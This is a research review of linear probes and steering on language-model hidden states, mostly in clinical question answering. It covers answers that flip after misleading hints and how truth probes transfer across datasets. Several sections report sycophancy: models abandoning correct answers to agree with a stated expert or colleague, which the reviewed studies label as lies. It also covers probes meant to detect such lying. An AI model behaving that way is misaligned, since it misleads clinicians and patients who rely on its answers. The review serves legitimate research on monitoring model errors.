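Researchers have trained probes on clinical material to detect what type of error a model made, how vague a question is and how strong the evidence for a claim is. Only one of the clinical studies described here examines answers that flipped after a misleading hint. A probe can detect error type, vagueness or strength of evidence well without predicting which answers will flip.

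### Why clinical questions are a hard test

A typical MedQA exam question describes a patient's history, symptoms and test results, then asks for a diagnosis or the next step. Much of the description fits several options, and a single finding can decide between them. In one question, a three-month-old girl struggles to breathe while feeding and has a heart murmur. The possible causes include a chromosome deletion and the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The website that published the question later added that the girl's muscles spasm when her blood pressure is taken, which points to the deletion. MedQA still contains the version without this detail.

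In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) traced the 63 MedQA test questions that OpenAI's o1 had answered wrongly back to their original websites. Fourteen of the questions lacked a figure essential to the answer, and another 12 had ambiguities that the websites have since corrected. So 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%) may have been due to flawed questions. Neither o1 nor the smaller o3-mini pointed out a problem with any of these 26 questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 pro did so for only six.

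These flaws matter most for accurate models. The 26 questions make up 2% of the 1,273 in the test set, so they could account for at most 6% of the errors of a model that misses 430 questions. A probe trained on the errors of a much stronger model would learn partly from faulty labels. The audit covered only the questions that o1 missed, so the other questions may contain more flaws.

A faulty question can also mislead a study of question-level gaps. A model can reasonably have a small gap between the two causes in the infant's case, because the text doesn't give enough information to choose between them.

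### An error signal that did not help to correct errors

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied wrong answers to MedQA questions that a model usually gets right. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 questions ten times, reasoning step by step. When at least six of the ten answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking" if their reasoning was longer than 200 tokens. Over 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so the label in effect covers occasional errors on questions the model can usually answer, whether or not too much reasoning caused them. These "overthinking" errors made up 31% of the wrong answers. A second language model sorted most of the others into factual errors and faulty logic.

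A linear probe on the last token of the complete response distinguished overthinking from the other two types of error with 71.6% accuracy. Liu's abstract gives this figure as balanced accuracy, but the detailed results show that it is plain accuracy. Always choosing "not overthinking" would have scored 66.7%. The balanced accuracy was 62.3%, the AUROC was 0.672, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors. Every response in this comparison was wrong, so the probe sorts errors by type and doesn't predict whether one will occur. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, was right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu concludes that the signal develops during the reasoning.

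Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding a direction to the hidden states while the model answered the 1,273 test questions. Liu tested 29 configurations, which varied the size of the added direction, the layers it was added to and how it was derived, such as from a difference of means or from the probe's weights. None reliably improved accuracy. The main configuration changed it by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4).

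The steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but it did not make the model more accurate. Pushing along a direction shared by all three error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Targeted steering also failed on science and mathematics questions, and nine configurations failed in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu checked the method by using it to change how often the model refused requests, and this worked.

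Each of the 29 tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement of 2.5 points, so the conclusion depends on all of them together. They are weaker evidence than 29 independent experiments because they share the same questions and use overlapping directions. A large improvement seems unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

### Why the signal might be hard to use

Liu's explanation is that the overthinking signal is entangled with the computation that produces right answers. To measure the overlap, Liu took the direction *v* from overthinking errors to right answers and compared it with the average of such directions for all three error types:

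specificity = ‖*v* − *v*_shared‖² / ‖*v*‖²

Here *v*_shared is the part of *v* that lies along the average direction. The value is 1 if *v* is perpendicular to the average direction and 0 if the two are parallel. The overthinking direction had a value of 0.119, which puts it about 20° from the average. The refusal direction, which Liu could steer, had a value of 0.999.

Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. This suggests that the model's accuracy depends on something along that direction. But when the test was adjusted for the spread within each group, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. Liu also accepts that the direction may be part of correct reasoning, with no separate error signal mixed in.

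A signal can therefore help predict an error without helping to correct it, because a probe can use any pattern that tends to accompany errors, while steering has to change something that causes them. Liu found no correlation between the probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it (*r* = −0.002).

An operator could still use such a signal to withhold doubtful answers. Liu trained another probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on the test questions was 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best of five simple uncertainty scores. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The model's own stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.635, but asking for it made the answers less accurate.

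Other interventions have had modest success. Liu trained a small non-linear network to adjust the hidden states, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. Liu, Liu and Wright raised the MedQA accuracy of a different 8-billion-parameter model from 56.8% to 59.7%. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features, and strengthened features active around words typical of reasoning. They didn't derive these features from labelled errors, so their result doesn't show that reversing an error signal can correct an answer.

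### Hints that flipped a medical model's answers

*Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering* (Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, 2026) comes closest to the problem of misleading clinical context. They gave MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, the MedQA test questions with and without a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that B is the correct answer", where B is wrong. The model had to answer with a single letter. It switched from the right answer to the suggested one on 135 of the 1,273 questions. That is 10.6% of all questions, so the rate among those it first answered correctly must be higher. In MedMisBench, the same model flipped at a far higher rate after false medical claims.

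For each flipped question, they subtracted the hidden state without the hint from the state with it:

δ = *h*(with hint) − *h*(without hint)

They averaged these differences at each layer to get a direction for the hint's effect, then subtracted a multiple of it from the hidden states while the model answered. This had almost no effect in layers before layer 20. It worked best at layer 29 of 62, where it restored the right answer in 21.9% of flipped cases. When the researchers applied the same change to prompts without a hint, the model kept 91.2% of its correct answers.

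They then divided the 135 differences into two clusters and used a separate direction for each. This restored up to 29.2% of the flipped answers, but the model kept only 73.0% of its correct answers on prompts without a hint. They consider this loss a critical barrier to clinical use. If most prompts contain no misleading hint, steering all of them could easily lose more correct answers than it restores. The averages include the flips used to test the steering, so the steering may work less well on new questions.

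The hint's effect was spread across many dimensions of each hidden state, and suppressing only those that changed most did not restore any answers. The overall direction of the change stayed similar from about layer 26 to layer 35, but the dimensions that contributed most to it varied by layer.

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz analysed only questions on which the model flipped its answer when given misleading context, so they can't show how those questions differed from the ones on which it kept its answer. They also used no neutral control sentence, so part of the measured difference may come from the longer prompt or the mention of an option.

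### Edited notes and diagnostic boundaries

*Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) edited the clinical notes themselves instead of adding a hint. The edits replaced medical terms with blanks, reversed findings ("has chest pain" became "no chest pain"), substituted synonyms, or changed numbers by 5% to 15%. Each type of edit affected between 0% and 100% of the relevant terms. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma-27B, made diagnoses from 100 synthetic notes covering seven diagnoses and 90 real hospital discharge summaries averaging 870 tokens.

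To measure whether an edit moved a note across a diagnostic boundary, Vijayaraj converted each note into a vector, reduced it to 30 to 40 dimensions, and trained a linear classifier to predict the diagnosis from the unedited notes. A crossing occurs when the classifier's prediction changes after the edit:

crossing rate = notes whose predicted diagnosis changes / all notes

The vectors come from two separate text encoders, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, not from the models that made the diagnoses. A crossing therefore shows that the text has changed in a way the classifier associates with another disease, but it gives no direct evidence about a diagnosing model's hidden states.

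Vijayaraj claims that crossings predict changes in the models' diagnoses, but the published figures don't establish this. The table that supposedly gives the crossing rate starts at 91% for unedited synthetic notes, where the rate must be zero by definition. The numbers appear to show how often the classifier and the diagnosing model agree:

| Edit | Synthetic notes, 25% edited | Synthetic notes, 100% edited | Real notes, 25% edited | Real notes, 100% edited |
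|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 55.3% | 35.3% | 51.9% | 42.0% |
| Reversed findings | 85.3% | 70.5% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Synonyms | 87.5% | 73.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Changed numbers | 89.3% | 89.3% | 68.6% | 68.1% |

On unedited real notes, agreement was only about 69%. If these figures do measure agreement, the classifier matched the models' diagnoses less often under the most disruptive edits, where a warning would be most useful. The figures also compare the classifier with the model's answer rather than the correct diagnosis, so they can't show that crossings identify wrong diagnoses.

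A changed diagnosis may be correct. If a note no longer mentions chest pain, or says the patient has none, a doctor might reasonably reach a different conclusion. Vijayaraj did not ask clinicians to judge whether the changes were justified, so the label records only whether the diagnosis changed. Reversed findings put false information into a note, but none of the edits adds an argument for a particular wrong answer.

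### Vague questions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, trained a probe to detect medical questions that are too vague to answer safely. They had a language model rewrite clear questions from three medical sets by leaving out clinical details, using less specific terms or introducing mild contradictions. Their AU-Probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. "AU" stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input rather than from gaps in what the model has learned. In one example, the probe gave a question about treating an itchy red rash a score of 0.82. The score fell to 0.39 when the user added that the rash had appeared the day before, after they used a new lotion.

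Across four models and three question sets, a probe separated vague from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.89 to almost 1.0. The baselines all measured the model's uncertainty, and none used only the question text. Since a language model wrote all the vague questions, the probe may have partly learned their style or length.

The researchers also tested whether the probe could improve answers. When it flagged a vague question, they replaced the question with its clear original, as if the user had clarified it. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.48 percentage points. But every question in this test was vague, so false alarms were impossible, and always asking for clarification would have clarified every question without the probe.

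The probe's labels mark each question as vague or clear, and none of the questions come with misleading context. Liu, Li and colleagues state that the probe doesn't detect clearly worded questions based on incorrect medical information. This limits its use against misleading context, because a false claim with a precise numerical threshold can make a prompt more specific.

### Strong and weak evidence

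*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether hidden states reflect the strength of evidence for a medical claim, which is distinct from whether the claim is true. The study used 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 20,611 claims, each with one of four evidence grades from high to very low. A linear probe on the last token of each claim had a median AUROC of 0.718 for predicting the grades, and the smallest model had the highest AUROC, at 0.757.

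When asked directly, the models named the right grade a median of 22.2% of the time, compared with about 47% for the probe. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain a signal they do not express. However, 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low", so always choosing "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time. The probe could learn how common each grade was from its training data, while the models could not.

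The rankings provide better evidence of a difference. The probe's scores had a median rank correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, compared with about −0.03 for the models' stated grades. But over 96% of the graded claims come from one database of clinical trials, where a claim's grade depends on how the trial's risk of bias compares with that of other trials in the database. A model can't easily infer this from a one-sentence finding.

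Tayebi Arasteh also found that the signal was distinct from truth and came largely from the wording of the claims. Such a probe would probably be unreliable on the false claims that mislead models most, because many of them sound like official guidelines and might look well supported. The study didn't test this. It labelled claims by the strength of their evidence, not by whether they were true or whether a model answered correctly, and it didn't add misleading context.

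### How much of this bears on misleading clinical context

| Study | What the main label records | When the measurement takes place | Misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | The type of wrong answer | After the answer | No |
| Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz | A flip | After the hint | Yes |
| Vijayaraj | A changed diagnosis | After the edit, in a separate encoder | Only false findings in some edited notes |
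| Liu, Li and colleagues | A vague or clear question | Before the answer | No |
| Tayebi Arasteh | The strength of the evidence | At the end of a claim | No |

Only Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz's study directly addresses errors under misleading clinical context, and it describes what happens after the hint. None of the five studies tests whether a measurement of the question alone predicts a flip. Wang and colleagues' measurements on BioMixQA and Dies and colleagues' medical statements don't test this either, and neither involves misleading text.

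MedGemma's flips could still provide a first clinical test. Because the hint comes last, researchers could measure the gaps before it and compare the 135 flipped questions with the questions on which the model kept its right answer. If there were 900 unflipped questions, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.03. That would be precise enough to distinguish a weak signal from chance, but probably not to show that adding the gap to the output margin raises the AUROC by a few hundredths.

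## Do probes and findings from one question set hold on another?

Probes often keep working on a new topic if the task stays the same, but they frequently fail when the task or the prompt changes. They also do poorly on answers that a model has changed to agree with a user, which are the closest published match to flips. A hospital would therefore need to check whether a probe trained on exam questions works on its own cases before using it.

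### How to read a transfer table

To measure transfer, researchers train a probe on each dataset and test every probe on every dataset. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on negated cities | Tested on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Negated cities | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Sums | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The diagonal (0.99, 0.98 and 0.68) gives each probe's result on held-out items from its own dataset. The other values are best compared with the diagonal value in the same column. The city probe scores 0.62 on sums, only slightly below the 0.68 of a probe trained on sums. On negated cities, it scores 0.10, compared with 0.98 for the probe trained on them. The city probe still separates true from false negated statements, but it ranks them the wrong way round.

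Averages can hide such reversals. A probe that scores 0.9 on one new dataset and 0.1 on another averages 0.5, which is chance level, although neither score is near chance. Transfer can also work from one dataset to another but fail in the opposite direction, so researchers test both.

A probe may transfer well or badly because of the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this with a classifier that uses only the wording, trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to another. The table compares its accuracy with that of Marks and Tegmark's probes.

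| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes' 0.97 must come from something else. In the second row, the wording is misleading, because a large first number makes "x is larger than y" more likely to be true and "x is smaller than y" more likely to be false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did almost as badly as the wording classifier, so it may have learned little beyond such cues.

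### New topics and new tasks

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made the task harder while keeping the topic the same. Their simplest statements are about which country one city is in. Others add a negation, combine two such statements, or are about whether exactly two cities in a list are in Germany. They also used equations with one to three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52.

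In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on the simplest statements transferred well to negated and joined facts at layer 25 of 32, but poorly to counts over five or six cities. A probe trained on a harder task, lists of two cities, still had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained the information, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues suggest that a model can check a list of two by comparing two facts, without counting.

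Topic similarity poorly predicted how well probes transferred. A probe trained on one-step equations averaged 0.96 on the simple, negated and joined statements about cities, far higher than probes transferred between the two counting tasks. The number of steps needed to check a statement seems to matter more, although the statements with more steps were also longer.

Two tests on more realistic material also show uneven transfer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that a small non-linear probe for mathematical errors transferred well from GSM8K to the harder OlympiadBench and vice versa. But the direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues derived from trivia questions was almost useless on GSM8K.

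*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that detect unsupported claims in generated text. Probes trained on the RAGTruth collection reached AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in HaluEval, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth also contains summaries, so training on summaries from one collection did not guarantee transfer to summaries from another.

### New layers and new prompts

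A probe that is nearly perfect on its own dataset may still fail on another if it was trained on the wrong layer. In Poulis and colleagues' study, probes trained on the simplest city statements were almost perfect on those statements from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This problem disappeared towards the middle of the network.

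The researchers explain this with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and the other also separates them but reverses when the statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Anyone who chooses a layer using only statements without negation could easily pick one where negation reverses the result.

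Whether a probe transfers also depends on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues presented the same statements either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple, negated and joined facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost at right angles, and probes trained without the question did not transfer reliably to prompts with it. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were much more alike. Misleading context changes a prompt far more than this question does, so a probe trained on bare questions needs retesting before it is used on prompts with added text.

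### New models

A probe trained on one model usually can't be used on another, because the models' hidden states may differ in length and their individual numbers have no shared meaning. Testing transfer between models normally means repeating the procedure on the second model and checking whether the finding still holds.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on eight Llama models using plain statements about six topics, then tested the probes on negated versions of those statements. The table shows the number of topics on which the AUROC was above 0.5.

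| Model | Topics with transfer (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently, but their choice of layer may explain some of the failures to transfer. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the general truth direction was only as strong as the direction that negation reverses. Probes trained on a later layer of the same model might have transferred better.

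*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested whether probes for one type of lie also detect other types. Using a model with 25 times as many parameters raised the transfer AUROC by only 0.030 on average.

The probes in *Grounding Probes* don't have to be moved between models. They use the hidden states of a separate "observer" model as it processes text that other models wrote, so one probe can check the output of many models. But the observer's hidden states can't be used to measure how far apart two answers are in the internal representations of the model that wrote the text.

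### Opposite conclusions about question answering

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no universal truth direction. They had three models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets and used a language model to check the answers against the correct ones. For each dataset, they trained a separate probe to distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

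Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test general knowledge. Probes trained on biology or mathematics questions mostly worked only on their own subject. The cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors was below 0.5 for most pairs, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

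Azizian and colleagues then tried to improve transfer. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh still did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh. Combining the six datasets' probe directions, with weights fitted to the seventh, didn't close the gap either, so the seventh dataset's direction must lie partly outside the space that the other six span. A network that chose among 16 specialised probes did no better than a single linear probe trained on the same data.

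They also tested how unreliable a probe's cut-off becomes on a new dataset. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. An ordinary probe accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of tests. A much more cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it also accepted only 24% of the right answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary probe.

*LLMs Know More than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) also found that error detectors did not generalize across datasets, even though using the tokens where information about truth is concentrated made errors much easier to detect. Another version of the work, *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, identifies these as the tokens containing the exact answer and describes generalization as skill-specific.

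Bao and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained probes on simple true and false statements and tested them in Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions from MMLU, trivia questions, questions about a supplied passage, and summaries. The probes generally did better than chance on all of these. On MMLU, they had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself.

The researchers also used a probe to filter 20 sampled answers to each trivia question. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were right. The filter therefore removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

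### What explains the disagreement

| | Azizian and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The model's own answers to questions | Simple statements on six topics |
| Label | The answer is correct | The statement is true |
| Main token | The stop token after the answer | The last token of the text |
| Main layer | The last of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B | Layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B |
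| Standard for good transfer | A probe trained on the test dataset | An AUROC above 0.5 |

The last row probably explains much of the conflict. If a transferred probe scored 0.70 where a dedicated one scored 0.85, Azizian and colleagues would call the result a substantial loss, while Bao and colleagues would call it a success. Both would be right, but the loss should matter more to an operator who needs to catch most errors.

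The source of the labels could also matter. When a probe is trained on a model's own answers, the right and wrong answers mostly belong to different questions. The probe can therefore learn which questions are hard in that dataset, such as those about obscure people. This won't help it with arithmetic. Simple statements contain less of this information because the true and false ones concern similar facts. That might explain why Bao and colleagues' probes did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. However, their MMLU test also used supplied answers, and only their trivia test used the model's own.

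Token position and model ability explain less of the disagreement. Azizian and colleagues got similar results one token earlier and at three quarters of the network's depth. One of their models was the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and Bao and colleagues used the base version for most of their tests, so a difference in ability can hardly explain the two papers' opposite conclusions.

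How well a probe trained on a mix of datasets performs depends on whether the mix includes the kind of data it is tested on. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did only slightly worse than seven dedicated probes. Probes did much worse when they left the test dataset out of training. Cho and colleagues had more success with a dataset left out, but the answers they used came from the datasets, not from the models.

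Training a probe on more examples of one type may make it worse on other types. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a probe's AUROC on new types of lies was steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while its AUROC on the type it was trained on kept rising. The probe had presumably begun to fit details specific to that type.

### Good transfer between kinds of truth, poor transfer to sycophancy

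In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest that both sides are partly right. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work across many kinds of material, some that work for only one kind, and others in between. They tested this in Llama-3.3-70B using definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments.

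Probes trained on any one of these five kinds transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes did little better than chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

To collect these answers, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert who stated an answer. If the expert's answer differed from the model's original one and the model switched to it, the researchers labelled the reply a lie. For comparison, they used the same biography and question but had the expert give the model's original answer. The model's reply therefore agreed with the expert in both cases.

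The results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. In that version, every "lie" is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and the lies are compared with right answers that the expert also supported. An ordinary truth direction should separate the two groups if it still tracks truth under social pressure, but it barely separates them. Part of the failure may come from the multiple-choice format, which differs from the simple statements used to train the direction. Testing the same questions without an expert would show how much of the failure is due to the format.

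Llama-3.3-70B switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was more confident in its original answer. This agrees with the evidence that small output margins make flips more likely. The probes failed, but they used hidden states from the model's reply, so they tested detection after the misleading text rather than prediction from the question.

Sycophantic answers were still detectable, since a probe trained on them scored above 0.95 on held-out examples. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together also did well on each kind, including sycophancy. So at least one direction works for everything tested, although training on ordinary statements doesn't find it. An operator would need labelled sycophantic answers to find such a direction, and it might not work for a new kind of pressure.

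The researchers included another set in which they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest. Because a true statement breaks that instruction, they labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. With these labels, a probe that detected only truth should score near 0 on ordinary statements, and one that detected only obedience to the prompt should score near 1. The result therefore suggests that the probe detected both, but truth more than obedience. Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" prompts exposed the same ambiguity between truth and obedience.

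Post-training seems to make sycophancy harder to detect with an ordinary truth probe. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar difference only with stronger constraints on the probe's weights. So a result from a base model may not hold for the chat version that people use.

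Changing the method might improve transfer between kinds of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that ordinary probes trained on one of six sets of lies had a transfer AUROC of 0.732, while a method based on directions associated with different personas reached 0.866.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

If two probes point in nearly the same direction, each should work on the other's dataset. But ordinary cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. Such dimensions have almost no effect on a probe's scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues instead used Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

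MCS(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √((*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B))

Here *w*_A is the direction of the probe being transferred, *w*_B is the direction of a probe trained on the new dataset, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the hidden states in the new dataset, true and false together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that dataset.

Suppose the two directions are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the two numbers in the hidden states are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.01. The two probes then rank the items almost identically, because their Mahalanobis cosine is (4 − 0.04) / (4 + 0.04) = 0.98. Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6, which makes them seem to disagree.

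In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They repeated the comparison in three models, at several layers, and on unrelated tasks such as classifying the sentiment of reviews. In each case, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 94% to 99% of the variation, and the ordinary cosine for 6% to 72%.

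They also explain why the relation is almost a straight line. Let *s* be the distance between the true and false averages along the transferred direction, divided by the spread within the groups. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the groups are equally large, and the best possible probe separates them very well, then

AUROC = Φ(*s* / √2)

MCS ≈ *s* / √(4 + *s*²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both values rise with *s* and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line:

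| *s* | MCS | AUROC | 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The relation weakens when these conditions don't hold, as the R² of a straight-line fit shows.

| Change | Data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.98 |
| Σ covers only the spread within each group | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.83 |
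| The new dataset's probe is a difference of means | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.79 |
| One group is much larger than the other in some datasets | Simulated | 0.84 |
| The groups are poorly separated to different degrees | Simulated | 0.67 |

Several of these conditions could easily fail in a study of flips. Many studies use a difference of means, flips can be rare, and a model may barely separate the right answer from a wrong one on hard clinical questions. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report that the groups were very well separated in all their datasets. But they measured separation on the same data they used to fit the probes, which tends to exaggerate it when each hidden state has thousands of numbers.

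Calculating the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled data from the new dataset. Someone with those labels could test the old probe directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

Cho and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues found that directions for different datasets are "almost at right angles", but a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence that two probes measure different things. Azizian and colleagues also measured the loss of AUROC, so their conclusion doesn't depend on cosines alone.

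### Whether the relation between distance and error transfers

Even a truth probe that works on every dataset wouldn't show that a small gap predicts errors on every dataset.

Comparisons between datasets are especially misleading. In this invented example, each dataset has 200 questions, half with a gap below the dataset's average and half above it.

| Dataset | Smaller gap | Errors | Larger gap | Errors |
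|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 0.4 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 | 50 of 100 |
| School science | 0.9 | 30 of 100 | 1.1 | 30 of 100 |
| General knowledge | 1.4 | 10 of 100 | 1.6 | 10 of 100 |

The wider a dataset's average gap, the fewer errors it has, without exception. If all 600 questions were pooled, a small gap would predict errors with an AUROC of 0.71, but within each dataset the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The gap only indicates which dataset a question came from, so it would not help a hospital whose questions are all clinical predict which answers are wrong.

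Pooling datasets can also hide a real relation. Suppose one dataset has 30 errors per 100 questions at a gap of 0.2 and 10 at a gap of 0.6, while a harder dataset has 60 errors per 100 at a gap of 1.2 and 40 at a gap of 1.6. Smaller gaps predict errors within both datasets, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.60. When the two are pooled, the AUROC falls to 0.39 because the harder dataset has wider gaps. Its gaps could be wider just because its answer options differ more in wording.

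In Wang and colleagues' four datasets, right and wrong options were generally further apart for biomedical and science questions than for logic and mathematics questions. If a model also made fewer errors on the biomedical and science questions, greater distance would seem to reduce errors, although the real cause could be the subject or difficulty of the questions.

### What a convincing test needs

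A study can separate the two kinds of relation by giving each dataset its own baseline error rate and comparing each gap with the average for its dataset:

log-odds(error) = α_dataset + β · (gap − average gap in that dataset)

A negative β means that the model makes more errors on questions with smaller gaps than on other questions in the same dataset. For flips, "error" would mean switching to the wrong answer that the misleading context supports. The researchers should also report β for each dataset separately, since a strong relation in one large dataset could hide its absence in others.

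Researchers would need to fix the layer, the method for fitting the direction and the expected sign of β before testing on new datasets. The sign is easy to overlook, but reversing the score after seeing the results turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, and a hospital without labelled outcomes couldn't know whether a high score predicts a right or wrong answer. Because models have different numbers of layers, a study could fix a rule for choosing the layer instead of a layer number, such as using the layer where a truth probe does best on the training datasets.

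The number of held-out datasets matters more than the number of questions in each. If gaps were unrelated to flips and the datasets were independent, β would be negative in a single dataset half the time, but in five out of five only about 3% of the time. MedMisBench has five sources, one of them very small, and MisleadQA could provide a non-medical set.

The models tested should be similarly varied. MedMisBench includes three open models, but they represent only two families because MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma. Yao and colleagues' work on output margins comes closer, with four question sets and models from five families. A comparable result for hidden states would have to show that the gap still predicts flips among questions with similar margins.
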